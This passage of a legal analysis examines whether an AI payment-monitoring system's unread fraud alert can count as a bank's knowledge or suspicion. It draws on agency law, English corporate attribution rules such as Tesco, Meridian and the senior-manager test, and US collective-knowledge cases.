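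The judges' reasoning about what a match reveals gives less support to the idea that Google knew. Prosecutors argued that the agent had only confirmed what Google's employees already knew. The Ninth Circuit rejected this because no identified employee knew what the images showed, and it said the images were "at most 'suspected'" illegal images until the agent looked. The judges used that phrase to explain how much the agent learned by opening the files, and they did not say who, if anyone, had suspected Wilson before then. A regulator might still quote it to show that a match is enough for suspicion. Judges disagree about how much a match reveals, since a California state appeals court had upheld the search of the same four images in 2020.

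### A functional account of knowledge

On a functional view, we can treat a system as knowing something, without looking for a human mind, if it can use the information as a person who knew it could. Chopra and White took this approach, which they call pragmatic, in their 2005 paper and developed it in a book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. They start from ordinary speech. Someone asked whether they know the time will often say "yes" while still reaching for their phone, because the answer is so easy to get.

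The book's account has four conditions, which Chopra, in *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information*, sets out in a blog post. An artificial agent knows a proposition if and only if:

1. the proposition is true;
2. the agent has ready access to the information in it;
3. the agent can use that information to carry out its function; and
4. the agent obtained access to the information through a reliable process.

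The monitor can know that the chief operating officer secretly owns the supplier only if that is true. If the owner is a stranger with the same surname, the monitor did not know it, however good its evidence looked. Nobody at the bank can tell on day 0 who the owner is, so the bank might discover only after a long investigation whether its system had known. The monitor may have a better claim to know smaller facts, for example that the same phone number appears on the supplier's invoices and in the officer's messages.

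The monitor has ready access to its conclusion from day 0. Chopra doubts that a system knows something it could work out only through an impractically long computation. Before day 0, the invoices and messages were in separate records and nobody had compared them. Once the monitor has compared them and stored the result with a score, the bank's software can retrieve it immediately.

Whether the monitor can use the information depends on its function. If it is meant to put doubtful payments in a queue, it used the information as soon as it raised the alert, but if it is meant to stop fraud, the alert achieved nothing for the 14 days before an analyst opened it. Chopra's example is Amazon's website, which knows a customer's address partly because it can use the address to send books there. By that standard, the case for attributing knowledge is stronger for a monitor that can freeze a payment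 than for one that can only rank alerts.

Reliability is the hardest condition for the alert to meet. Chopra includes it to rule out information that a system has stored by accident, and the alert is more than an accident. But if 17 of every 100 alerts with this score are wrong, the process fails about one time in six. Few people would claim to know that a colleague was corrupt because a source with that record had told them. The alert therefore probably falls short of knowledge, even under an account designed to include software.

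Chopra and White's conditions are for knowledge, however, and a suspicion can be false. An analyst who suspected the officer on good evidence still suspected him, even if he turns out to be innocent. A functional account of suspicion must therefore drop the first condition. It probably must also drop the fourth, at least in English law, because a suspicion in the *Da Silva* sense need not be reasonable.

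Without the reliability condition, a system need only have ready access to some possibility and be able to use it, which is true of almost any output of any monitor. If a programming error made the monitor flag every supplier whose name begins with Q, the bank would count as suspecting them all. English law doesn't need to require reasonable grounds for human suspicions because it still requires the person to believe that there is a real possibility of crime. A functional account can't rely on such a belief. Its supporters could keep the reliability condition for software alone, but they would then need to explain why they demand more of software than of people.

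### What the word "suspects" requires

A court could adopt the functional view without contradicting the Proceeds of Crime Act, which uses the words "knows or suspects". The obvious objection is that suspicion requires thinking and software does not think, but the word "think" comes from the judges in *Da Silva*. They were distinguishing a real suspicion from vague unease in the mind of a human defendant, and had no reason to consider machines.

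The offences apply to a "person" who suspects, and an AI monitor is not a legal person. To treat its alert as a suspicion, a court would have to find that the monitor itself could suspect, then attribute that suspicion to the company, which is a legal person. The court would also be extending a criminal offence to people or companies who had suspected nothing in the ordinary sense, which judges are usually reluctant to do.

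*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues more broadly that legal intent has never been simply a matter of what was in someone's head. In contract law, for instance, courts hold people to what their words and conduct reasonably convey, even if they were privately joking. American statutes also allow software to make contracts that no human has reviewed, and the company's decision to use the software supplies the intent. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat what an AI system does as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without treating the system as a person or as conscious.

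They propose five factors for deciding when to do so: how far the system acts on its own initiative, whether it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. To test persistence, they asked an AI agent to build a working server while they introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent often changed its method and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal.

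A monitor that only reads payments and assigns scores shows little initiative or persistence. Its outputs may be hard to explain, and finance is one of the settings that Gervais and Nay consider high-risk, so some of their factors apply. They apply much better to a monitor that works as an agent. Such a system might detect the payments, look up the supplier in a company register, check whether the shared surname is a coincidence, and write a two-page note concluding that the officer probably owns the company. The note could read just like a memo by a junior employee who suspected the officer.

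This is the best case for calling an alert a suspicion, but basing it on *The Phantom Agent* raises two difficulties. The first is that a company can form an intention in advance much more easily than a suspicion. It can decide to be bound by whatever contracts its software makes, because it does not need to know the terms to accept the risk. The manager who tells the monitor to raise an alert at 0.80 may well think that payments above that score are often corrupt, but she has never heard of this supplier.

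The other difficulty is that Gervais and Nay themselves oppose attributing intent to AI systems in criminal law. They argue that punishment requires someone who can be blamed, and the same system might meet a test of intent in a civil claim but fail it in a prosecution. English banks report suspicions to avoid committing criminal offences, so Gervais and Nay's argument for attributing intent is weakest in the area of law that *Shah* concerned. It would be easier to use where a late report leads only to a civil penalty, if the wording of the law allows it.

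### How often an alert is right

Even if software cannot suspect anyone, the analyst who reads an alert can. Whether she should depends partly on how common wrongdoing is among the payments that the monitor checks, which statisticians call the base rate. Suppose that the bank runs a cruder monitor instead, which checks 100,000 payments, and that 0.1% of them, or 100, are wrongful. It catches 90% of those, so it raises 90 correct alerts and misses 10. It also wrongly alerts on 5% of the other 99,900 payments, which is 4,995. The share of alerts that are right is therefore:

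90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

The monitor catches 90% of wrongful payments, but most of its alerts are wrong because there are 999 innocent payments for every wrongful one. Even a small error rate among the innocent payments therefore produces thousands of false alerts. Reducing that rate from 5% to 1%, while still catching 90% of the wrongful payments, would raise the share of correct alerts from 1.8% to about 8%. Even at 1.8%, the alerts are useful, because a flagged payment is about 18 times as likely to be wrongful as one chosen at random. A payment that isn't flagged has only about a 0.01% chance of being wrongful.

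The alert about the chief operating officer, with its score of 0.83, comes from a more selective monitor. If that monitor is well calibrated and alerts only at 0.80 or above, at least 80% of its alerts should be right. But an uncalibrated score can be badly misleading. Real frauds are so rare that developers often train a model on a sample in which half the payments are fraudulent. A score of 0.83 from such a model means the evidence favours fraud by about five to one. If the odds of fraud were 1 to 999 before the model scored the payment, the chance of fraud is now only about 0.5%.

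The *Da Silva* judges gave no figure for "more than fanciful", so it is unclear whether a 1.8% chance qualifies. A prosecutor would point out that 1.8% is about one chance in 56, and that nobody would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing. Something can be unlikely without being fanciful, and the judges deliberately set the threshold low.

The defence could reply that, on this argument, the bank would suspect every customer it has. Before the monitor has looked at a payment, the chance that it is wrongful is one in a thousand, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash would also keep most people off the aircraft. In *K Ltd* the Court of Appeal defended the reporting system partly because it interfered with trade only to a limited extent. If every alert at this bank led to a report, the bank would have to hold up about 5% of all payments, and more than 98% of those would be innocent.

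The defence has the better argument where the analyst knows only that the monitor has flagged a payment and that 1.8% of such alerts are right. That gives her a good reason to look at the payment, but hardly a view about it. If she then sees that the monitor flagged it because the supplier's invoices carry the officer's own phone number, she may well think there is a real possibility of fraud, and then she suspects it, whatever the accuracy of alerts overall. A colleague who has closed 50 false alerts that week might look at the same invoices, assume this is another false alert, and suspect nothing. Under the *Da Silva* test, both could be telling the truth about whether they suspected fraud.

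A monitor's score is better understood as evidence for a suspicion than as a suspicion itself. When a sniffer dog sits down beside a suitcase, a customs inspector who sees it has a reason to suspect the owner, but nobody would say that the customs service suspected the owner while the inspector was looking the other way. A bank's monitor may give every payment a score, including 0.02 for the electricity bill, and it would be odd to say that the bank slightly suspects its electricity company. A manager chose the threshold that separates flagged payments from the electricity bill. Suppose an analyst reads an alert about payments to a supplier, believes it, and suspects an officer. If the manager then raised the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 and the monitor no longer flagged those payments, the analyst would still suspect the officer.

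## Attributing the alert through employees, agents and senior managers

American and English courts use different rules to decide whether an analyst's view of the alert about the chief operating officer counts as the bank's. American courts mostly use agency law, which covers even junior staff. English courts look for someone much more senior, at least in criminal cases. The choice of rule can move the start of the bank's duty by weeks. Any rule that attributes a person's knowledge or suspicion to the bank is hard to apply to day 0, when nobody had read the alert.

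### What an agent knows

Agency law covers people, called agents, who act on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control. A company's employees are its agents. The Restatement (Third) of Agency summarizes American case law, and judges often follow it although it is not itself law. Under the doctrine of imputation in section 5.03, a principal has notice of a fact if its agent knows or has reason to know it and the fact is material to the agent's duties. This is true even if the agent never passes the information on.

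The American Law Institute (2018), which publishes the Restatement, describes a federal appeal about roof shingles, *Dye v. Tamko Building Products*. Homeowners hired roofers, who ordered, opened and installed shingles with contract terms printed on the packaging. The court held the homeowners to those terms, even though the roofers had handled the packages.

On day 0 the bank has nobody in the roofers' position. Section 5.03 applies only if there is an agent, and an agent must be a person. According to a comment to section 1.04, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and is instead an instrument of the people who use it. So there is no agent whose knowledge the law could impute to the bank, whatever the monitor has detected.

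A person has reason to know something when the facts they already have would lead a reasonable person to infer it. Before day 14 the analyst has no facts about this supplier, so she has no reason to know what the alert contained, though a regulator might argue that she did because it was in her queue. Even if she should have worked through the queue faster, section 5.03 does not impute everything that an agent would have learned by working harder. Someone who wants to rely on what she should have found needs a trigger with its own standard of diligence, like the American rule on health data.

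On day 14 she opens the alert. Reviewing alerts is her job, so the contents are material to her duties, and the law imputes them to the bank even if she tells nobody. She probably can't prevent that imputation by reading only the first page. If that page shows the officer's phone number on the supplier's invoices, she has reason to know that the officer and the supplier may be connected.

Section 5.03 imputes notice of facts, but a suspicion is an attitude to facts. On day 14 the bank has notice that the phone numbers match, which is nearly all that the American test of "reason to suspect" requires. If the trigger were actual suspicion, a court would also have to find that the analyst suspected the officer and attribute her suspicion to the bank along with her information. By day 30 the second analyst has concluded that the matter is suspicious. The bank employs her to make such judgments,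 so it would then find it hard to deny having a suspicion.

The section also applies only to the principal's legal relations with "a third party", and its drafters had in mind people such as customers, lenders and suppliers. A regulator enforcing a reporting duty isn't an obvious example, so a court has to decide whether the legislature meant ordinary imputation to apply. American courts often attribute employees' knowledge to companies in regulatory cases, but they do so by interpreting the statute, and a statute with a deeming rule may lead to a different result.

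The comments to the Restatement justify imputation partly by its effect on incentives. A principal that is held responsible for what its agents know will choose them carefully and make sure important facts reach the right people. The same reasoning would support a rule that covered the monitor, since a bank held responsible for unread alerts would read them sooner. But section 5.03 requires an agent who knows or has reason to know, and a court that extended the rule to software on this ground would be applying it without one.

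### When the only reader is the suspect

The chief operating officer is also an agent of the bank and has known about the supplier from the beginning. If the law imputed that knowledge to the bank, the bank would have known of the fraud before its monitor raised any alert, and its report would have been overdue before anyone honest could have made it.

Under section 5.04 of the Restatement, the law usually does not impute an agent's knowledge to the principal if the agent acts adversely to the principal, intending to serve only their own purposes or someone else's. Loewenstein (2013), in *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement*, describes this exception as covering conduct that is "entirely adverse" to the principal.

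The word "entirely" limits the exception. If the supplier is a shell company that delivers nothing, the officer is stealing $240,000 and the exception applies. But if the supplier cleans the bank's offices at 20% above the market price, the officer can say that he was buying a service the bank needed. A regulator could then argue that he was acting partly for the bank, so his knowledge counts as the bank's. The bank would reply that he hid his ownership purely for his own benefit. A court would have to decide whether to look at the purchase as a whole or only at the concealment.

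Suppose a badly designed queue sends the alert to the chief operating officer, who opens it on day 2 and closes it as a false alarm. The alert's contents are certainly material to his job. But because he closed it to protect himself, agency law ordinarily doesn't attribute his knowledge of it to the bank under section 5.04.

This protection has two exceptions. The first covers third parties who dealt with the bank in good faith, such as a lender who relied on the officer's assurances. The second applies if the bank ratified what the officer did or knowingly kept a benefit from it. Neither fits a regulator very well, because a regulator does not deal with the bank as a lender does, and the bank cannot knowingly keep a benefit until someone other than the officer finds out what happened.

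The result changes if anyone honest sees the alert. If the officer orders an analyst to close it, and she reads it and obeys out of fear, the law would probably impute what she read to the company because she is not acting solely for her own purposes. If she is taking a share of the money, section 5.04 may apply to her too.

### Notices from outside

Agency law has a separate rule for notifications, which are formal notices given to affect legal rights, such as a tenant's notice to end a lease. Under section 5.02, a notification to an agent with authority to receive it counts as notice to the principal. If the tenant delivers the letter to the right office, it generally counts as notice to the landlord even if nobody there opens it.

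This rule does not fit an alert that the bank's own software produces, though it seems promising for an unread alert. The monitor is not a person giving notice, and it has no legal rights that a notice could affect. A bank also cannot sensibly give itself notice.

Suppose an outside vendor runs the monitor, and its contract requires it to email the bank at a particular address about any score above 0.80. If the vendor sends the email on day 0, the bank may have notice that day as between the two companies, which would matter if the bank later accused the vendor of failing to warn it. It is less clear whether a regulator could also rely on the email, because a notification mainly affects relations between its sender and recipient.

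Section 5.02 also has an exception for adverse agents. If the vendor sends the email to the chief operating officer, and knows or has reason to know that he is acting against the bank, the notice does not bind the bank. A vendor that sent an email accusing him of secretly owning the supplier would find it hard to deny that it had reason to know, although it might argue that none of its staff had read the email either.

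### Treating the software as an instrument

If a program is an instrument of the company that uses it, one might be able to attribute its output directly to the company, without looking for an agent. An early case on this point, *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, 1972), also concerned what a company knew.

Alfred Bockhorst let his car insurance lapse in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on Saturday, 4 October, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque to State Farm's local agent, Richard Dame, and told him about the accident. Dame collected the cheque at about 1 p.m. and sent it to the regional office without mentioning the accident or the time. On Monday Dame told a claims adjuster about the accident. The adjuster told the claims superintendent, who warned the division that handled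 policies. Meanwhile, staff had entered the payment into a computer, which issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, before the accident. State Farm posted the notice on 10 October and waited more than a month before telling Bockhorst that he was not covered.

Bockhorst argued that State Farm had waived its right to refuse him. Under Kansas law, a company waived a right only if it knew of the right, had all the facts and gave the right up intentionally. State Farm replied that an unthinking computer had reinstated the policy. The judges rejected this argument. They wrote that a computer follows the information and directions its human programmers supply, and added, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." They held that using a computer had no effect on the company's responsibility for its employees' mistakes.

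A regulator could quote that line against the bank, but the decision attributes knowledge of the accident to State Farm through its employees, not its computer. The adjuster and the superintendent knew by 6 October, four days before the notice went out. The computer had no information about the accident and only reinstated the policy. The judges noted some doubt about whether a local agent's knowledge would have been enough under Kansas law, and relied on employees with greater responsibilities.

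The bank's position is the reverse, because its software had the information and its staff did not. *Bockhorst* would help a supplier whose payment the monitor had automatically frozen, since the bank could not deny that it had frozen the payment. But the case doesn't show that the bank suspected anyone. If no State Farm employee had heard about the accident before 10 October, Bockhorst would probably have lost, because nobody at the company would have known of the right it had allegedly waived.

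### The programmer's knowledge

In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) had to decide what a company knew when its software made contracts overnight. B2C2 traded cryptocurrency on Quoine's platform. B2C2's director, Mr Boonen, had written trading software that offered to sell ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the going rate, whenever the platform had too few orders to indicate a market price. In April 2017 faults in Quoine's systems emptied the order book and forced the sale of two customers' positions, and the platform bought ether from B2C2 for them at that price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

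Quoine argued that the contracts were void because its customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known this. Nobody at B2C2 was awake when the contracts were made. Four of the five judges held that when a contract is made by a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, a court should look at what the programmer knew. The court considers the programmer's knowledge from the writing of the program until the contract, so a programmer who learns of a mistake and leaves the program running to profit from it cannot plead ignorance. Boonen, the programmer, had set the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He did not know that only a mistaken buyer would ever pay it, so Quoine lost on this point.

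*Quoine*, unlike the other software cases here, is directly about whose knowledge counts when a program acts, but it gives a regulator little help with the alert on day 0. The engineer who trained the bank's monitor has never heard of the supplier, but the majority did not require a programmer to foresee the exact mistake. They thought it was enough if the programmer knew that the offer would only ever attract a mistaken buyer and intended to exploit that. The nearest equivalent would be an engineer who knew that payments of a certain kind were always corrupt. The bank's engineer could not know that, because some alerts with a score of 0.83 are false even if the monitor is well calibrated.

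It's also doubtful whether the decision covers trained systems. The trial judge had expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article about mistake in Singapore contract law, discusses systems that do not always give the same output and run without human involvement. But the bank's monitor might well be deterministic in the narrow sense that it gives the same payment the same score every time, even though nobody chose the pattern that produces the score. Looking to the programmer makes much less sense for a trained model than for older compliance software, whose programmer decided what it should flag.

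Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. On this approach, it did not matter that everyone had been asleep, because anyone who had seen the trades would have recognized an error. He noted that Boonen had looked at the trades in the morning and emailed Quoine at 6:15 about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

Under Lord Mance's test, a court would consider what a reasonable analyst would have thought on day 0 with the invoices and messages in front of her. She would have been suspicious, so the bank would be treated as suspecting from day 0, even though nobody looked for two weeks. But Lord Mance proposed the test for equitable relief from a contract, in a case about whether it was fair for a trader to keep a windfall. If a court used it to interpret "suspects" in a statute, the word would mean the same as "has reason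 to suspect", a reading that the judges in *Da Silva* rejected.

### The vendor as agent

A company that supplies a program can be an agent, although the program itself cannot. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and all of them rejected him, one at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday for discrimination, and in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (July 2024) the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of the claim to go ahead.

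American discrimination law defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could plausibly be an agent, because its customers had allegedly given it the traditional function of rejecting applicants or recommending them for interview. Workday's alleged use of AI to perform this function made no difference. A company that sold a spreadsheet would not be an agent, even if an employer used it to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

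The judge treated Workday, not its software, as the agent, although she did write of an "automated agent". Her decision did not attribute Workday's knowledge to anyone. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate, and she held that mere awareness of their effects would not be enough.

In *Mobley*, the judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California came closest to the bank's problem with a hypothetical in which a vendor knows that its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically black college, but the employers using it don't. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. The judge concluded that, unless the vendor itself could be liable, apparently nobody would be. Section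 5.03 might have led to a different answer, because if the vendor were the employers' agent, its knowledge would normally be imputed to them. The court did not discuss that possibility. Because the hypothetical assumes that the employers remain ignorant, *Mobley* gives little, if any, support to the idea that a bank knows what its vendor knows.

The case is still going on, and the following rulings all concern the vendor's own liability. Judge Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants in 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. In June 2026 she kept the California-law claims alive, partly because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from that state, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In July she refused to let Workday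 appeal immediately against her ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The vendor's role matters most to a bank when the vendor's staff read alerts. Some banks pay an outside firm to do the first review. An analyst at that firm might open the alert on day 3 and find the matching phone number. If the firm is acting as the bank's agent, the law may impute what she found to the bank that day, 11 days before any of the bank's own staff look at the alert. If the vendor only runs the software on its own computers, nobody there has read the alert either, so it makes no difference whether the vendor is an agent.

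### People who stand for the company

English agency law also has rules of imputation, but for most crimes that require a state of mind, English law has traditionally used an identification rule. A prosecutor had to prove that someone who was the company's "directing mind and will" had committed the crime. The leading case is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass*, which the House of Lords decided in 1971.

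A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the reduced packets and charged a customer the full price for an ordinary one. The shop's manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco was prosecuted for a misleading price and relied on a statutory defence, that it had taken proper care and the fault was "another person's". The House of Lords accepted the defence because the manager of one shop among hundreds did not count as the company. The company's directors might count, as might others to whom they had given full control over some part of its business.

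Under this rule, the bank suspects nothing on day 14 or day 30. Neither analyst runs any part of the bank, and both are much more like the shop manager than a director. The bank would suspect something only when the second analyst's conclusion reached someone near the top and that person agreed with it, perhaps on day 35. The rule therefore favours large organizations, because the people who handle alerts are further from the board. *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), by the law firm Slaughter and May, says that in practice the old rule covered only board members, and that critics thought it set too high a bar for prosecutors.

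The chief operating officer's knowledge may count as the bank's. English courts do not have a single rule for this situation. When a company sues a dishonest director for what he stole, they often refuse to attribute his knowledge to the company, because doing so would defeat its claim. The question is different when a regulator is enforcing a duty to report, and the Privy Council has considered a fairly similar one.

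### Whether *Meridian* could reach the monitor

*Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995) was an appeal from New Zealand to the Privy Council, whose decisions English courts treat as highly persuasive. Meridian's chief investment officer, Koo, and a colleague used money Meridian managed to buy 49% of a New Zealand company. They had a corrupt purpose and hid the purchase from the board. New Zealand law required a buyer to give notice as soon as it knew, or ought to have known, that it held at least 5% of a listed company. Meridian gave no notice and said it had not known about the holding.

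Lord Hoffmann held that where the ordinary rules do not settle the matter, a court must ask whose act, knowledge or state of mind the particular statute was meant to count as the company's, given its words and purpose. That person is not always the company's directing mind. This statute was meant to inform the market quickly about who was buying large holdings, so the knowledge of the person who had bought the shares with the company's authority counted as the company's. Meridian therefore knew because Koo knew, even though he had a corrupt motive for keeping quiet. If only the board's knowledge had counted, boards would have had a reason to pay as little attention as possible to their investment managers.

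There is a serious argument that a detection duty allows a court to treat the monitor's output as the bank's knowledge. Such a duty exists to get information to the authorities early. Meridian gave Koo the job of buying shares, just as the bank has given its monitor the job of spotting suspicious payments, and the monitor checks hundreds of thousands of payments that no employee ever sees. Lord Hoffmann's point about incentives applies almost word for word to a bank that hires too few analysts to read its alerts. A company's mind is in any case a legal construction. Anyone who accepts that Koo's knowledge was Meridian's, even though no one on the board shared it, can't easily object that treating the monitor's output as the bank's knowledge is artificial.

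*Meridian* is difficult to apply to an AI system's alert because Koo, whose knowledge was attributed to the company in that case, did know about the shares. The decision lets a court choose whose existing state of mind counts for a given purpose, but it does not create a state of mind where there was none. A court would have to accept something like Chopra and White's functional account of knowledge before it could use *Meridian* to attribute the alert to the company, and it would then be making two changes to the law in one case.

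The Law Commission also says that, under the present law, a company is generally criminally liable only if a court can attribute to it the acts and state of mind of "a relevant natural person", unless some other provision makes it liable for an associated person's offence. Its paper doesn't consider AI monitors. It leaves open whether any gap matters, since people and companies already escape liability for some harms. The question would be whether the gap defeats the purpose of the rule.

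English criminal courts have also been cautious with *Meridian*. In *R v St Regis Paper Co* (2011), a technical manager at a paper mill had deliberately falsified environmental records. The Court of Appeal refused to attribute his intention to the company because it saw nothing in the environmental regulations that justified departing from the *Tesco* rule. If a court will not attribute the intention of the manager responsible for the records to the company, it is unlikely to attribute a program's output to a company under a criminal statute that uses the word "suspects".

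The argument works better for a regulatory duty that depends on awareness. Suppose a British company's monitor detects at 2 a.m. that someone is copying its customer database. The rule on notifying data breaches doesn't identify whose awareness counts, and it exists so that victims can be warned quickly. A court could still achieve much of that purpose by counting the awareness of the security engineer on duty, so that the company became aware when she saw the alert on her screen. The court would need to rely on the monitor's own detection only if nobody was on duty. No English court appears to have decided such a case.

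A less ambitious use of *Meridian* is more likely to succeed against the bank. A court could hold that, for a duty to report suspicious payments, the bank's state of mind is that of whoever it has appointed to assess alerts. The bank would then suspect the officer on day 30, when the second analyst reached her conclusion, or on day 14 if the first analyst already suspected him, even if no director did. A statute that included "ought to know", as New Zealand's did, might allow an earlier date, because the court could ask when a competent person in charge of the queue would have known.

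Koo's case also makes it harder for the bank to avoid being attributed the chief operating officer's knowledge in England than under section 5.04. A regulator could argue that Koo's corrupt motive for silence did not protect Meridian, so the officer's should not protect the bank. The bank could answer that Koo was the person Meridian had authorized to acquire the shares and the fact to be disclosed was the company's own holding, whereas here the matter to report is the officer's crime against the bank. If the officer's knowledge counted as the bank's, the bank would breach its duty to detect insiders as soon as one decided to steal, and such a duty would make little sense.

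### The senior-manager test

Parliament has since widened the group of people who can make a company guilty. Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made an organization liable for certain economic crimes if a senior manager committed them while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. According to CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Act of that name received royal assent on 29 April 2026 and applies the same model to all offences. Its section 250 replaced section 196 on 29 June 2026.

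Slaughter and May explain that a senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in making decisions about, or actually managing, the whole or a substantial part of the organization's activities. The test depends on influence rather than job title, so it may cover regional managers and the heads of business divisions. According to an article on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles, the provision adds to the common-law rule, which prosecutors can still use. They need not show that the organization authorized the conduct or was aware of it.

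The test attributes whole offences, though, not knowledge alone, so a senior manager must first have committed a crime. No senior manager has read the alert on day 0, and only analysts have read it by day 14 and day 30. If the bank's compliance procedures work as they should, the test gives a later date than American agency law does. It might give an earlier one if the bank sends the head of financial crime a weekly list of every alert above 0.80, with names and reasons, and the day 7 list includes the chief operating officer. The head of financial crime has then arguably received, personally, information that gives reasonable grounds for suspicion under section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act. If he does nothing for long enough to commit the offence of failing to report, the bank may have committed it too.

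The officer's own crimes put the bank in more immediate danger. A chief operating officer is almost certainly a senior manager, and approving payments is an ordinary part of the job. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) warns that a company can be liable even where it is the victim of its senior manager's offence. So the bank could in principle be guilty of the fraud that lost it $240,000, whether or not its monitor had detected anything. In the United States, a prosecutor would have to show that the officer meant to benefit the bank. English law now has no such requirement when a company is liable through a senior manager, and good procedures are no defence.

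Prosecutors may still decide not to bring a case. As of May 2026, according to Slaughter and May, they had brought none under the 2023 version of the test. They must also consider whether a prosecution is in the public interest, and the firm expects it to count against prosecution if the matter was concealed from the company and the company investigated promptly once it came to light. The bank can show that the officer hid the supplier, but it will find it harder to prove that it investigated promptly if its records show that the alert went unopened for 14 days.

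## Collective knowledge and knowledge held in the company's systems

The rules of attribution in agency law and English criminal law start from one person who knows or suspects something. Some American courts have added together what several employees know, under a doctrine called collective knowledge. The doctrine could matter to the bank because the evidence against the chief operating officer was in several places. Suppose a clerk in the payments department has processed the supplier's invoices and knows the address printed on them, while a clerk in the personnel department knows that the officer lives at that address. They have never discussed the address and had no reason to. On day 0 the monitor compares the two sets of records, finds the match and raises the alert.

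### A bank that did not report cash withdrawals

The leading case is *United States of America v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. American banks had 15 days to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than that from one branch. Each time he handed a single teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and took the whole sum in cash at once. The bank filed no reports on these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. A jury convicted the bank of 31 felonies but acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers.

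The bank was guilty only if it had acted wilfully, so prosecutors had to prove that it knew about the reporting requirement and meant to disobey it. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank knew of the requirement if any employee knew of it through their work. The judge added that if one employee knew one facet of the requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, "the bank knows them all".

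On appeal, the bank argued that this instruction invited the jury to convict it for poor internal communications. The judges called the instruction "not only proper but necessary" because large companies divide knowledge into small parts. They said a company cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had enough of the parts to understand the whole.

The jurors could add together employees' knowledge of the law, not their knowledge about the customer. The tellers had seen McDonough's withdrawals themselves, and the open question was whether anyone understood that several small cheques could make one reportable transaction. A prosecutor who cited this case against the bank with the monitor would instead have to add up facts about a suspect. The appeal judges' reasoning is broad enough to allow that, since they relied on an earlier decision about any "information obtained by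 several employees", but their own case did not require them to combine such facts.

To find wilfulness, the jurors had to find that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or that the failure resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". Adding up employees' knowledge did not prove this either. There was evidence of both. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff had speculated that he was a bookmaker. In August 1984, while the bank still had time to report the last withdrawal, law enforcement officers told it directly that his withdrawals were reportable. It did nothing for nine months. On this evidence, the jurors could perhaps have convicted the bank without combining employees' knowledge.

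### Two courts that refused to add

In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (D.C. Circuit, 2010), the company was advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling radioactive materials. Its contract required it to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any that arose. It was also working for businesses involved in recycling such materials from a government site in Tennessee. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalizes anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. The trial judge told the jury to treat everything the company's employees knew as "one collective pool of information". The jury found against the company, and the judgment came to about $6.5 million.

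The appeals court set aside the judgment under the Act and ordered a new trial because the instruction let the government prove knowledge from "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" held by people who might never have been in contact. The company could have lost even if nobody there knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if it had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. That would have made it liable for negligence, but the Act requires actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth.

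The judges gave two reasons for not following *Bank of New England*. First, they read it as requiring wrongful intent by specific employees. That reading is not quite right, because the jury could have relied on the organization's indifference instead. Their second reason is more convincing. The First Circuit wanted to stop companies from escaping liability by dividing up knowledge, and Congress had already addressed that problem by including deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard in the False Claims Act. The government can try to prove either one if a contractor's structure keeps it from learning that its claims are false.

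Halabi (2016), in *Collective Corporate Knowledge and the Federal False Claims Act*, describes federal courts as divided on collective knowledge and argues that they should allow it. He would let companies defend themselves by proving that they were merely negligent or mistaken. Part of his argument is that bad news moves up a large firm slowly, loses its urgency on the way, and may never arrive if employees fear for their jobs. A rule that requires proof that a single person was well informed therefore favours firms in which nobody is.

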